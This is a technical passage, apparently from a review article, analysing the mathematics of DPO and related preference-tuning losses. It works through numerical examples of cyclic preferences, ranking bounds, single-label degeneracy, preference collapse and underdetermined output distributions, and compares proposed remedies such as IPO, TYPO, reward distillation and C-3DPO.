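The results for single pairs assumed that training could set Δ for each pair independently. A language model has less freedom, because it gives each answer one score. For any three answers A, B and C, the score differences must cancel around the triangle:

Δ(A, B) + Δ(B, C) + Δ(C, A) = 0.

DPO can therefore match all three preference probabilities only if their log-odds cancel in the same way. Human preferences need not have this property.

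### Cycles and the triangle-curl

Preferences are cyclic if, for example, answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. A cycle can arise even if every annotator is consistent. If a third of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A.

Wills and colleagues measure the problem by adding up the log-odds around the triangle, a sum they call the curl. Each preference of 0.7 contributes log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847, so the curl is 2.54. If the log-odds were differences between scores, the curl would always be zero. Their *triangle-curl*, written T here, is the average squared curl over triples of answers, with each answer drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. They prove that T is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

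In the cycle, DPO does best by giving all three answers the same score, because the comparison with B raises A's score as much as the comparison with C lowers it, and the comparisons for B and C cancel in the same way. Every Δ is then 0 and every forecast is 0.5. The expected log score is 0.693, whereas forecasting the true probability of 0.7 would give 0.611. A larger network can't reduce this excess of about 0.082 nats per pair (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural).

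Preferences can also have curl without forming a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.7, the curl is 0.847. When annotators compare the three pairs equally often, DPO's best fit predicts 0.64 for the first two pairs and 0.76 for the third. The ranking is right but the probabilities are slightly wrong, and the excess loss is only about 0.008 nats.

For a sufficiently flexible model, Wills and colleagues bound the smallest achievable excess loss on both sides:

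δ²T/6 ≤ excess loss ≤ T/24.

The lower bound requires every true probability and every forecast to lie between δ and 1 − δ. Both bounds come from the curvature of the expected logistic loss, which is at most 1/4 everywhere and at least δ² in that range. The loss therefore grows roughly with the squared distance between the true log-odds and the model's score differences, and the smallest possible average of that squared distance is T/3. A less flexible network adds a second term to the upper bound, and this term shrinks as the network grows.

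We can check the bounds using the 0.7 cycle. Three independent draws from A, B and C produce three different answers 2/9 of the time, and the curl is zero otherwise, so T ≈ 1.44. With δ just below 0.3, the bounds are about 0.022 and 0.060. The actual excess is 0.055, which lies between the bounds. It is less than 0.082 because a third of the random pairs pair an answer with itself.

Another inequality connects the excess loss to the accuracy of preference decisions. A decision counts as correct if the policy has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's, compared with the reference policy, and ties get half credit. Wills and colleagues prove that

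best possible accuracy − accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess loss).

For the cycle's three distinct pairs, the right-hand side is 0.41. The actual shortfall is 0.2, since equal scores give an accuracy of 0.5 and the best possible is 0.7. A model that ranked the answers A, B, C would have a higher accuracy, 0.57, but also a higher log loss. So when preferences have curl, the scores that minimise DPO's loss aren't always the ones that predict the most winners.

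With cyclic preferences, DPO's forecasts also depend on which pairs annotators compare. Suppose they compare only A with B and B with C, and 70% prefer the first option in each pair. DPO fits both preferences and forecasts that A beats C with probability 0.84, even if 70% of people prefer C to A. Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl to future work, so a developer can't yet compute these bounds for a real dataset.

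IPO has a different consistency condition from DPO because its link is a straight line. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.7, IPO can fit all three pairs only if A beats C with probability 0.9, whereas DPO needs 0.84. Each loss can therefore fit some preferences that the other can't. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* calls IPO "preference model free" because its derivation doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model. That fairly describes IPO's objective. When annotators compare random pairs, IPO's best score for an answer is its average win rate divided by τ, plus a constant, which is meaningful even when preferences are cyclic. But using IPO's Δ to predict the result for one pair still assumes that the differences add up.

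### When the link is unknown

Preferences of 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.9 for A over C have curl under the logistic link but not under IPO's linear link, so curl can be a sign of the wrong link. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) allows the link to be any increasing function. It assumes that each answer has a reward and that preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards. Economists call this a single-index model because the prompt and the two answers affect the choice only through one number. The paper also assumes that the language model can represent the best policy within a fixed distance of the reference.

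Given enough varied triples, one can learn both the link and the scores, up to a constant factor, because score differences add. If A leads B by u and B leads C by v, then A must lead C by u + v. One could try to stretch the score differences and adjust the link to compensate, but the only stretching that preserves all these sums is multiplication by a constant. The constant doesn't matter, because Kallus sets the policy's distance from the reference separately.

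He proposes three ways to train the policy. The first alternates between improving the policy and fitting the best increasing link. The second estimates the link by averaging the labels of pairs with similar score differences. The third needs no link, because it takes two comparisons at a time and trains the policy to make the score difference larger where the first answer won than where it lost. The practical version of this method still uses a logistic loss.

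Kallus tested the methods on simulated preferences, using a mixture of two logistic curves as the link. With 1,000 comparisons per run and 1,000 runs, all the methods did well when the link was logistic. As he moved the curves apart, making the link less logistic, DPO's policies earned less reward, while the averaging method performed best throughout. DPO also got worse in a small experiment with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 5,000 prompts. Kallus generated the preferences in both experiments, so the results show what a wrong link can do without measuring how poorly the logistic link fits people's preferences.

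Scores can't reproduce the 0.7 cycle even if the link is unknown. Under any increasing link that treats the two answers symmetrically, all three score differences would have to be positive, but they must add up to zero.

### Choices among three or more answers

Some developers show annotators a longer list and ask for the best answer. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives each answer y on the list the probability

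e^(r(y)) / Σ e^(r(y′)),

where the sum runs over the list. Under this formula, the ratio between two answers' probabilities is the same whatever else is on the list. This property is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that preferences about text violate it. Suppose people must name their favourite pet, and half of them choose "dog" and half "cat". If we add "feline", the formula predicts a third for each word. In reality, half would still choose "dog", and the cat lovers would split between two words for the same animal.

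This can reverse a learned preference. In an example from the paper, 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another. A list contains two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, so the choice shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Training with the log score fits these shares perfectly, which gives the less popular kind a reward that is log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 higher. For a pair with one answer of each kind, the same rewards predict that 57% of people will choose the answer that only 40% prefer.

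Xu and colleagues reproduced this with reward models based on a small version of PaLM 2. The prompt was a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. Simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. Reward models trained on one answer from each source picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each training list had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%. The three GPT-4 answers split their 70% share, so each won less often than the single GPT-3.5 answer.

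The paper suggests converting each choice from a list into several pairwise comparisons. The obvious conversion, which counts the chosen answer as beating every other answer on the list, doesn't help. In the 60/40 example, the answer of the less popular kind beats a given answer of the popular kind in 40% of cases and loses to it in 30%, so it again wins 57% of their comparisons. A complete ranking from each annotator would fix the problem, because 60% of annotators would then rank each answer of the popular kind above the other kind.

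### Models that can't separate every pair

Cycles would be a problem even for a model that could give every answer any score. Real networks also tend to give similar scores to similar texts. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) examines whether a low preference loss still guarantees a correct ranking for models with this limitation. It defines ranking error as the share of labels for which Δ has the wrong sign.

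They call a class of models equicontinuous if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is some pair of answers whose scores no model in the class can separate by ε or more. This is weaker than the usual mathematical definition. They also assume that for every pair some model in the class gets the order right, and that the class includes a model that scores all answers equally. They then look for a function Γ that satisfies

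excess ranking error ≤ Γ(excess loss)

for every model in the class and every distribution of preferences. "Excess" here means the amount above the best model in the class. (The general statement has correction terms that are zero in the example below.) They prove that if Γ is non-decreasing and continuous at zero, it must be at least 1 everywhere. Since an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, the guarantee is useless.

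The proof uses a tolerance ε and one pair of answers whose scores differ by less than ε under every model in the class. Suppose everyone prefers the second answer. Some model ranks the pair correctly, so the best ranking error is 0. A model that gives both answers the same score has an error of 1, because Mohri and Zhong count a tie as a prediction for the first answer. Its logistic loss is log 2, and no model in the class has a loss below log(1 + e^(−ε)), so its excess loss is at most ε/2. With ε = 0.01, a model can be within 0.005 of the best possible loss and still get every label wrong. As ε shrinks, the excess loss goes to zero while the ranking error stays at 1.

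However, the proof uses a different pair for each tolerance. For any fixed pair that the models can separate by some amount d, an excess loss below log 2 − log(1 + e^(−d)) guarantees the right order. The theorem rules out a single guarantee for all possible data, but it doesn't show that DPO misranks any particular dataset.

The abstract also claims that minimising the loss "to zero" can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. In the proof, only the excess goes to zero, and the loss itself stays near 0.69. A loss near zero does guarantee a good ranking, because each misranked label adds at least log 2 to the total loss. A model with an average loss of 0.07, for example, misranks at most about 10% of labels. Because the loss in the proof stays near 0.69, the theorem also doesn't contradict the accuracy inequality of Wills and colleagues, who compare the model with the best possible function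 of any kind.

Mohri and Zhong restore a guarantee by requiring every model in the class to score the two answers in every pair at least γ apart. With the logistic loss and the same correction terms, the excess ranking error is at most the excess loss divided by βγ, where β multiplies the score difference inside the loss. If a network's preference between two answers changes as the prompt varies continuously, the score difference must pass through zero, which violates the requirement. They note that the theorem therefore applies only to models that have discontinuities or the same preferences for every prompt. They also prove that plain DPO is safe on a finite set of unanimous, non-contradictory labels if the model can rank all the pairs as labeled and scale up its scores.

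For ordinary networks, the paper recommends a target margin γ inside the loss, as in SimPO. The resulting bound has an extra term for how badly the models miss the margin. On the single pair from the proof, this term approaches 1 as ε shrinks. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, it is about 0.99, so the new bound is almost as uninformative as the old one. The same kind of bound holds for ordinary DPO, where γ = 0. The paper describes margins as necessary for consistency, but its results support this only for the strict requirement that ordinary networks can't meet.

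### Structure-aware margins in practice

A fixed margin requires the same separation between two paraphrases as between a right answer and a wrong one. Mohri and Zhong's structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) makes the margin proportional to the distance between the two answers, measured, for instance, by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. They tested it on two datasets, with five runs per method. The table shows how often each model ranked test pairs correctly, with the pairs split at the median distance between answers.

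| Model and test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, distinct answers | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, similar answers | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, distinct answers | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, similar answers | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

An automatic judge also preferred the SA-DPO version of Qwen2.5 to the DPO version in 58.5% of comparisons. The ranking gains are consistent, but small except on the most ambiguous pairs.

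Ranking responses correctly and estimating preference probabilities correctly are different goals. A target margin can protect the ranking against small errors in Δ, but it also distorts the probability σ(Δ), as it does in SimPO.

In another experiment, Mohri and Zhong trained models on 100 synthetic pairs in which both answers meant the same thing. DPO stopped at a loss of 0.17 and a score difference of about 1.70, while SA-DPO reached a loss of 0.003 and a difference of about 6.32. The researchers count this as a success for SA-DPO and say that DPO creates an artificial preference to satisfy its margin. But standard DPO has no target margin, and SA-DPO's margin is close to zero for such pairs. The logistic link converts the score differences to forecasts of 85% for DPO and 99.8% for SA-DPO. If annotators are really indifferent between two paraphrases, the right forecast is 50%, and SA-DPO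 is further from it.

The paper also compares loss shapes. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human comparisons, with a margin of 1, ranking accuracy was 71.6% for DPO's logistic loss, 94.5% for IPO's squared loss and 99.7% for a cubic hinge, max(0, 1 − u)³, where u is the score difference minus the margin. Mohri and Zhong attribute the differences to how steeply each loss penalises large violations. Unlike SLiC's hinge, the cubic hinge also recovers preference probabilities. Without a margin, its minimiser satisfies

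η/(1 − η) = ((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ))²,

so a preference of 0.6 gives Δ ≈ 0.10 and a preference of 0.9 gives Δ = 0.5. Adding a margin γ only multiplies these values by 1 + γ. It is therefore possible to choose a loss that penalises violations steeply without losing the size of the majority.

### One label per pair

All of these calculations use the true η, which takes many annotators per pair to estimate. With a single label, every pair looks unanimous, so DPO's loss for it has no finite minimiser. The loss over a whole dataset has no finite minimiser either if the dataset is separable, meaning that some assignment of scores puts every chosen answer above its rejected one, because scaling those scores up always lowers the loss. If each answer appears in only one pair, a flexible enough model can always fit such scores.

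The training data then push every forecast towards certainty, even if the true preference is 0.7. Δ therefore grows without limit, and since the chosen answer's probability can't exceed 1, the rejected answer's probability must fall to zero. This happens for every positive β, so β no longer controls how far the policy finally moves from the reference. When the true preference is 0.7, there is a 30% chance that the eliminated answer is the one most people prefer.

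This is the main argument for IPO. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) credits Azar and colleagues with the analysis for DPO and points out that separate reward models have the same problem. IPO maximises the preference probability, while DPO in effect maximises its log-odds, which give much more weight to changes near certainty. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the log-odds, slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the first change is only 0.009 and the second is 0.4.

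With one label, IPO stops at its target, which fixes the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. This limits how much a single label changes the policy, but IPO's link converts the target to a forecast of exactly 1, so its estimate of the preference is as overconfident as DPO's. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that fixing the ratio still leaves the probability of an answer that nobody compared undetermined.

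Limited capacity weakened the ranking guarantee, but it provides some protection here because, in practice, a model has to treat similar pairs alike to some extent. If it can't tell ten pairs apart and their labels split seven to three, DPO's best Δ for all ten is 0.85, the same as for one pair with ten labels split that way. A larger model that can tell the pairs apart may fit each label separately.

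Wills and colleagues avoid infinite scores by clipping them to [−B, B]. Their bound on the excess loss then has two additional terms, one for the flexibility of the network and one for chance variation in the data. With B = 3 and 60,000 comparisons, the chance term alone is about 0.067 nats at 95% confidence. This worst-case figure is nearly as large as the loss from the 0.7 cycle.

### Soft labels and label smoothing

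A *soft label* replaces the 0 or 1 with an estimate q of the preference probability. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes two sources for such estimates, votes from several annotators and scores from an AI judge. The natural extension of DPO's loss is

−q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ),

which is smallest when σ(Δ) = q. The minimiser is finite unless q is 0 or 1, and the forecast is as good as the label. Small panels solve only part of the problem. If the true preference is 0.7, five annotators will agree unanimously about 17% of the time, and Δ is again unlimited for those pairs.

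*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* derives its soft labels from differences in quality. If a human or an AI judge rates both answers, the method uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the gap between the ratings into a probability, which rises from near 0.5 for a small gap to near 1 for a large one. The forecasts depend on the scale used in this conversion. At 0.5 per rating point, a one-point gap means a preference of 0.62, and at 2 per point it means 0.88. A model trained with this loss will learn either number, so someone has to check the scale against how often people choose the higher-rated answer.

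Label smoothing is simpler and needs no extra information. It replaces every label of 1 with 1 − ε and every 0 with ε. With ε = 0.1, DPO's target for a single label becomes log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20, so the forecast is 0.9 for every pair that the model can fit separately, regardless of the true preference. With many labels per pair, the minimiser satisfies

σ(Δ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)η.

A true preference of 0.7 then gives a forecast of 0.66. Anyone who knows ε can invert the formula and recover 0.7, so the smoothed loss is still strictly proper under the corrected link.

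Smoothing adds to the distortion from labelling mistakes instead of correcting it. If annotators record the wrong answer 10% of the time, a true preference of 0.7 appears in the data as 0.66, and smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the forecast further, to about 0.63. Recovering the true preference requires applying the inverse formula twice, once for the smoothing and once for the mistakes.

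## Why scoring pairs correctly leaves the full distribution open

Suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, every pair has plenty of labels, and training reaches the lowest possible loss. DPO then forecasts each comparison in the dataset correctly. But a language model answers a prompt by sampling from a distribution over every text it could write, and annotators have seen almost none of those texts.

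### Two policies with the same loss

Take a prompt with only four possible answers, to which the reference policy gives the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Annotators compare only A and B, and 80% prefer A. With β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest at Δ = log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, which requires

π(A)/π(B) = (0.4/0.3) × 4 = 16/3.

Very different policies satisfy this condition:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Expected DPO loss |
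|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.693 |
| First optimum | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.500 |
| Second optimum | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.641 | 0.321 | 0.500 |

Both optima predict that 80% of annotators will choose A. But under the second, A is 12.5 times less likely than before training, and the two answers nobody compared rise from 30% of the model's output to 96%. More labels for A and B can't distinguish the two policies, because the loss depends only on the ratio π(A)/π(B). IPO, the SLiC hinge and SimPO also impose only one condition each on the two probabilities, though the condition differs.

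The KL penalty in the original objective would select a single best policy if the rewards of all four answers were known, but comparing A with B reveals only r(A) − r(B). The first optimum is the best policy if the reward of C and D is midway between A's and B's, and the second is the best policy if their reward is about 3.7 higher than A's. A separate reward model would lack the same information and would have to estimate the rewards of C and D from their text, but a developer could inspect those estimates.

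### When comparisons do determine the distribution

The comparisons form a graph with a point for each answer and a line between any two answers that annotators compare. Each line fixes the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, provided neither answer wins every time. Ratios multiply along a path, so comparing A with B, B with C, and C with D also fixes π(A)/π(D). If paths join all the answers, the graph is *connected* and every ratio is fixed. The ratios then determine the whole distribution, because the probabilities must add up to one.

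When the graph falls into separate pieces, the comparisons fix the proportions within each piece but not the total probability of each piece. The example has three pieces, {A, B}, {C} and {D}, which leaves two of the three totals free. Connecting n answers takes at least n − 1 comparisons. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, so no dataset can connect more than a tiny fraction of them. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) uses a common method for UltraFeedback, a dataset with four rated answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. The method pairs the best-rated answer with one of the others at random, so each prompt's graph has a single line.

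Statisticians have studied scores that depend only on ratios of stated probabilities. *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) uses a graph to define which outcomes are neighbours, and the score for an outcome depends only on the stated probabilities of that outcome and its neighbours. One way to build such a rule is to give each pair of neighbours its own proper score and add up the scores. If the outcome is A or B, the score for that pair evaluates π(A)/(π(A) + π(B)) as the forecast probability of A, given that one of the two occurs. If anything else happens, the pair's score is zero. A forecaster can then use a distribution known only up to a constant factor, which helps when the normalising constant is hard to compute. DPO has a similar benefit when Z cancels.

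The resulting rule is proper on any graph but, by the argument about paths, strictly proper only on a connected one. On a disconnected graph, reporting the true distribution is optimal, but so is any other forecast with the right proportions within each connected component.

Cutting a line can be useful if something else fills the gap. Dawid and colleagues consider a lake with an unknown number N of fish. On each of c occasions someone catches a fish at random, tags it and puts it back. The number of times a given fish is caught roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean θ = c/N, but nobody can count the fish that were never caught. The researchers therefore cut the line between "zero times" and "once", and obtain the simple estimate

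θ = (c − f₁)/n,

where n is the number of different fish caught and f₁ is the number caught exactly once. Suppose 100 catches bring up 80 different fish, 64 of them only once. Then θ = 0.45 and N ≈ 222, so about 142 fish were never seen. The score contains no information about those fish, and the estimate comes entirely from the Poisson formula. A language model also extrapolates from labelled answers to unlabelled ones, through the parameters they share, but nobody chose those parameters as a theory of what people would think of the unlabelled answers.

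### Why maximum likelihood leaves no such gap

Ordinary language-model training uses the log score, −log π(y), for each text y in the data. Suppose the texts in the four-answer example come from the first optimum. The expected log score is then 1.04 for the first optimum and 2.98 for the second, which receives a large penalty whenever A or B appears. The score uses only the probability of the text that occurred, yet it determines the whole distribution, because a model can raise the probability of C only by lowering the probability of other answers.

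With more than two outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper scoring rule that depends solely on the probability assigned to the actual outcome. *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* (Dawid, Musio and Ventura, 2014) credits this theorem to Bernardo (1979). It calls such a rule strictly local, and uses "separable" for a wider class that includes the Brier score.

The proof is short if the scores are differentiable. Let s_x(q) be the score when x happens and the forecaster gave it probability q. If honesty is optimal, shifting a tiny amount of probability from x to another outcome y can't change the expected score, so

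p_x s_x′(p_x) = p_y s_y′(p_y).

With a third outcome, p_x can vary while p_y stays fixed, because the third probability can change to keep the total at 1. Both sides must therefore equal a constant, −λ, and integrating gives s_x(p) = a_x − λ log p. With only two outcomes, p_y must equal 1 − p_x and the argument fails, so the Brier score can grade a forecast of one comparison using only the probability of the actual winner. With many outcomes, it also requires the sum of the squared probabilities of all outcomes, which for a language model means every possible text.

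The log score needs normalised probabilities, which a language model produces automatically because its next-token probabilities always add up to one. The constant that DPO avoids computing, Z, is part of the reward, not the policy.

### Proper for which forecast?

Zhou and colleagues write that "the log-loss of DPO is strictly proper", referring to the forecast of which of two answers an annotator will choose. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, describe a DPO-tuned model as "not trained with a proper loss", referring to the model's distribution over whole answers to a question, compared with the true answers. Both statements are correct because they concern different forecasts.

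Nakkiran and colleagues group answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and ask whether the total probability a model gives its most probable meaning matches how often that meaning is right. Training on whole texts with the log score encourages this match. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is correct only 60% of the time, reducing the probability of every phrasing of its most probable answer on those questions can lower its loss.

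DPO provides no such incentive. Suppose A and B in the four-answer example are two ways of saying "Paris", and C and D both say "Rome". The two optima have the same DPO loss, but the first assigns Paris a probability of 76% and the second only 4%. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO but doesn't rule it out, so they tested existing models for calibration.

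### How β sharpens preferences

Even a connected graph wouldn't make DPO's policy a forecast of how many people prefer each answer. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write the optimum as

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × (η/(1 − η))^(1/β).

The exponent 1/β exaggerates majorities when β is below 1. If 60% of people prefer A, the odds are 1.5, and with β = 0.1 they become 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. If the reference policy gave the two answers equal probability, the trained policy gives A 98% of their combined probability. With a 51% majority, A would get 60%.

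Anyone who knows β and both policies can still recover the correct forecast of 0.6 from σ(Δ). But a user who only reads sampled answers will hardly ever see the answer that 40% of people prefer. Researchers often call this near-disappearance of minority preferences *preference collapse*. A developer may want this for a factual question, but it is harder to defend for a question of taste.

In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) examine what happens as the regularisation weight β approaches zero. They simulated three answers with preference shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the first beats the second with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 0.67, and the probabilities for the other pairs are calculated the same way. With β at 10⁻⁵, DPO and IPO both converged to a policy that always gives the first answer. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in a broad family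 that includes both methods approaches the preference shares in this limit.

They also show that losses in this family can't improve the policy on some prompts without disturbing it on prompts where the reference is already right. Suppose the reference gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, exactly matching people's preferences. DPO with β = 1 multiplies the reference's ratio of 1.5 by the preference ratio, also 1.5, which raises the first answer's probability to 69%. DPO always applies the preferences as a correction to the reference, even if the reference already reflects them.

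Their alternative loss, TYPO, has two terms. The first is the log score of π(A)/(π(A) + π(B)) as a forecast that an annotator prefers A, and it doesn't use β or the reference policy. The second is the average of −log π(y) over texts sampled from the reference policy, which keeps the trained policy close to it. In the three-answer simulation, TYPO came close to the true shares. In the four-answer example, TYPO's optimum with a tiny weight on the second term is (0.56, 0.14, 0.20, 0.10). A and B divide their original 70% in the ratio 4 to 1, and C and D keep their reference probabilities, so the second term determines the part of the distribution that the comparisons leave open.

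One can also remove the sharpening within the original objective. The KL penalty combines two quantities:

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = entropy of π + average of log π₀(y) over answers from π.

The first rewards variety and the second rewards answers that the reference considers likely. Standard tuning multiplies both by β, so weakening the pull towards the reference also weakens the reward for variety. Suppose the entropy has its own weight α. The best policy then satisfies

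π(A)/π(B) = (π₀(A)/π₀(B))^(β/α) × (η/(1 − η))^(1/α).

With α = 1, a 60% majority contributes odds of 1.5 whatever the value of β, and β controls only the influence of the reference. As β approaches zero, the policy's probabilities approach the preference shares. Setting α = 1 changes which policy is optimal for given rewards, but it can't supply rewards for answers that nobody compared.

### Degenerate optima and reward distillation

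*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where each pair has one label and no answer appears in more than one pair. As before, a flexible enough model drives the probability of the rejected answers towards zero at any β. The paper proves that each chosen answer need only keep some positive probability, however small, so the optima include policies that place nearly all their probability outside the training data.

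Taken literally, every language model puts almost all its probability outside the training data. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so even the reference policy almost never reproduces a labelled answer. The worrying optima are those that favour texts unlike any in the data. The theorem allows such policies, but whether training finds them depends on how the network generalises and which path the optimiser takes.

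The paper's main remedy is *distillation*. It first trains a separate reward model on the preferences and then fits the policy by minimising

(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − Δ)²,

where Δ is DPO's score difference. The reward model's outputs are finite, so Δ has a finite target even when a pair has only one label. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation recovers the best policy for the KL-penalised objective if the training data cover every possible pair of answers. A connected graph would be enough, because reward differences add up along paths. But if a developer distils on the preference pairs alone, the loss again sees only ratios, and both optima in the four-answer example remain possible.

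A second remedy, pessimistic DPO, adds the penalty γ KL(π₀ ‖ π) to DPO's loss. Apart from a constant, this is the log score of the policy on texts drawn from the reference, much like the second term in TYPO. It penalises a policy for giving too little probability to any text that the reference might produce, so it does depend on where the remaining probability goes.

The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts to test robustness to a misleading dataset. Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model to serve as the ground truth, relabelled the data with it, and selected sets of 30,000 pairs. The share of pairs won by the longer summary ranged from 20% to 80% across the sets. When shorter summaries won at least half the time, all the methods that used distillation achieved higher reward than DPO and IPO. The best was usually a version that distilled from five reward models with different length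 biases and included the pessimistic penalty. Pessimistic DPO without distillation did no better than the distillation methods.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers introduced no bias, the gains were small. The five-model version beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, against 64.2% for DPO. These results support distillation, but they don't show that it works by closing the gap in the distribution. The researchers measured reward and win rates, not the probability of unlabelled answers, and distillation without the pessimistic penalty also beat DPO on the biased data.

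### Constraining the probability of the pair

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as having one equation for two unknown probabilities. Their method, later renamed C2-DPO, adds a second equation:

φ(π(y⁺)) + φ(π(y⁻)) = φ(π₀(y⁺)) + φ(π₀(y⁻)),

where φ is any increasing function. The right-hand side stays constant during training, so the two probabilities can't both fall. If the labels favour y⁺ without being unanimous, the solution always gives the chosen answer more probability than the reference did and the rejected answer less. In practice, the method adds a penalty for violating the equation instead of enforcing it exactly.

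With φ(p) = p, the pair's total probability stays the same. In the four-answer example, A and B start with a total of 0.7 and end at 0.59 and 0.11. The chosen answer can gain at most the probability that the rejected one started with. If both start at 10⁻³⁰, the chosen answer's probability can at most double.

With φ(p) = log p, the product of the two probabilities stays the same, so the chosen answer's probability rises by the same factor as the rejected one's falls. The changes can be much larger, and sometimes impossible. In the example, A has probability 0.80 and B has 0.15, which leaves only 0.05 for C and D. If 90% of annotators preferred A instead of 80%, the two equations would require a probability of 1.2 for A. Long answers have such small probabilities that a required value above 1 is unlikely in practice.

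Asadi and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its answers with those of a DPO-tuned model on 200 held-out prompts. The logarithmic version did better than the one that preserves total probability. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, it also scored higher than DPO and three other methods designed to prevent collapse.

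The researchers also found that raising the probability of the chosen answer doesn't always produce the best model. They write that the best performance usually comes from raising the probability of some unseen answers. This is plausible, because tuning is meant to improve answers to new prompts, and the ideal reply may not be in the dataset. A method that stops probability from leaving the labelled answers could therefore block useful changes.

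### Comparing labelled answers with everything else

Guo and colleagues call the gap *likelihood underdetermination* and trace it to one part of DPO's loss. For a single pair, the expected loss equals

−(η − ½)Δ + KL(½ ‖ σ(Δ)) + log 2.

The first term, the optimiser, pushes Δ towards the majority's choice. The second, the regulariser, is the KL divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability σ(Δ), and it pulls Δ back towards zero. The two terms balance at σ(Δ) = η. Since the regulariser doesn't contain η, one can apply it to unlabelled pairs, although ordinary DPO applies it only to labelled ones.

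Applying the regulariser to all pairs connects the graph. If an optimum exists, it multiplies the reference probabilities of all unlabelled answers by the same constant. Answers that win more than half their comparisons on average get a larger multiplier, and those that lose more than half get a smaller one.

The paper attributes the gap to the incomplete regulariser. But multiplying the probabilities of all labelled answers by the same factor also has no effect on the optimiser, because the positive and negative contributions cancel. The labels don't contain the missing information, and the full regulariser replaces it with an assumption. One version of the method, PRO-P, makes the assumption explicit by treating every comparison between a labelled and an unlabelled answer as a tie. This is often an absurd forecast of what people would prefer, since most unlabelled texts are gibberish and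 people would reject them. But it does little harm to the policy, because the reference model already gives gibberish almost no probability.

The invented ties do affect the forecast for real pairs. In the four-answer example, PRO-P approaches the first optimum as the weight on unlabelled answers goes to zero. When labelled and unlabelled answers have equal weight, the predicted preference for A over B falls from 0.80 to 0.65. The following values come from solving each method's equations for the example:

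| Method | A | B | C and D together | Forecast for A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | not fixed | not fixed | not fixed | 0.80 |
| Pessimistic DPO, tiny γ | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| C-3DPO, φ(p) = p | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| C-3DPO, φ(p) = log p | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| PRO-P, tiny weight on unlabelled | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| PRO-P, equal weights | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

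The methods differ on C and D because the data contain no information about them. Only pessimistic DPO also determines how much of their combined share goes to each.

PRO leaves open how probability is divided among the unlabelled answers because nobody can compute its regulariser over every possible text. Guo and colleagues instead combine all unlabelled answers into a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled answers. They argue that fixing this total stops the probability of any one unlabelled answer from growing indefinitely. For long answers the limit is weak, since the hyper response has almost all the probability before and after training. The regulariser then mainly keeps the labelled answers near their reference probabilities. It can keep those probabilities from collapsing, but it barely restricts which unlabelled answers the model writes.

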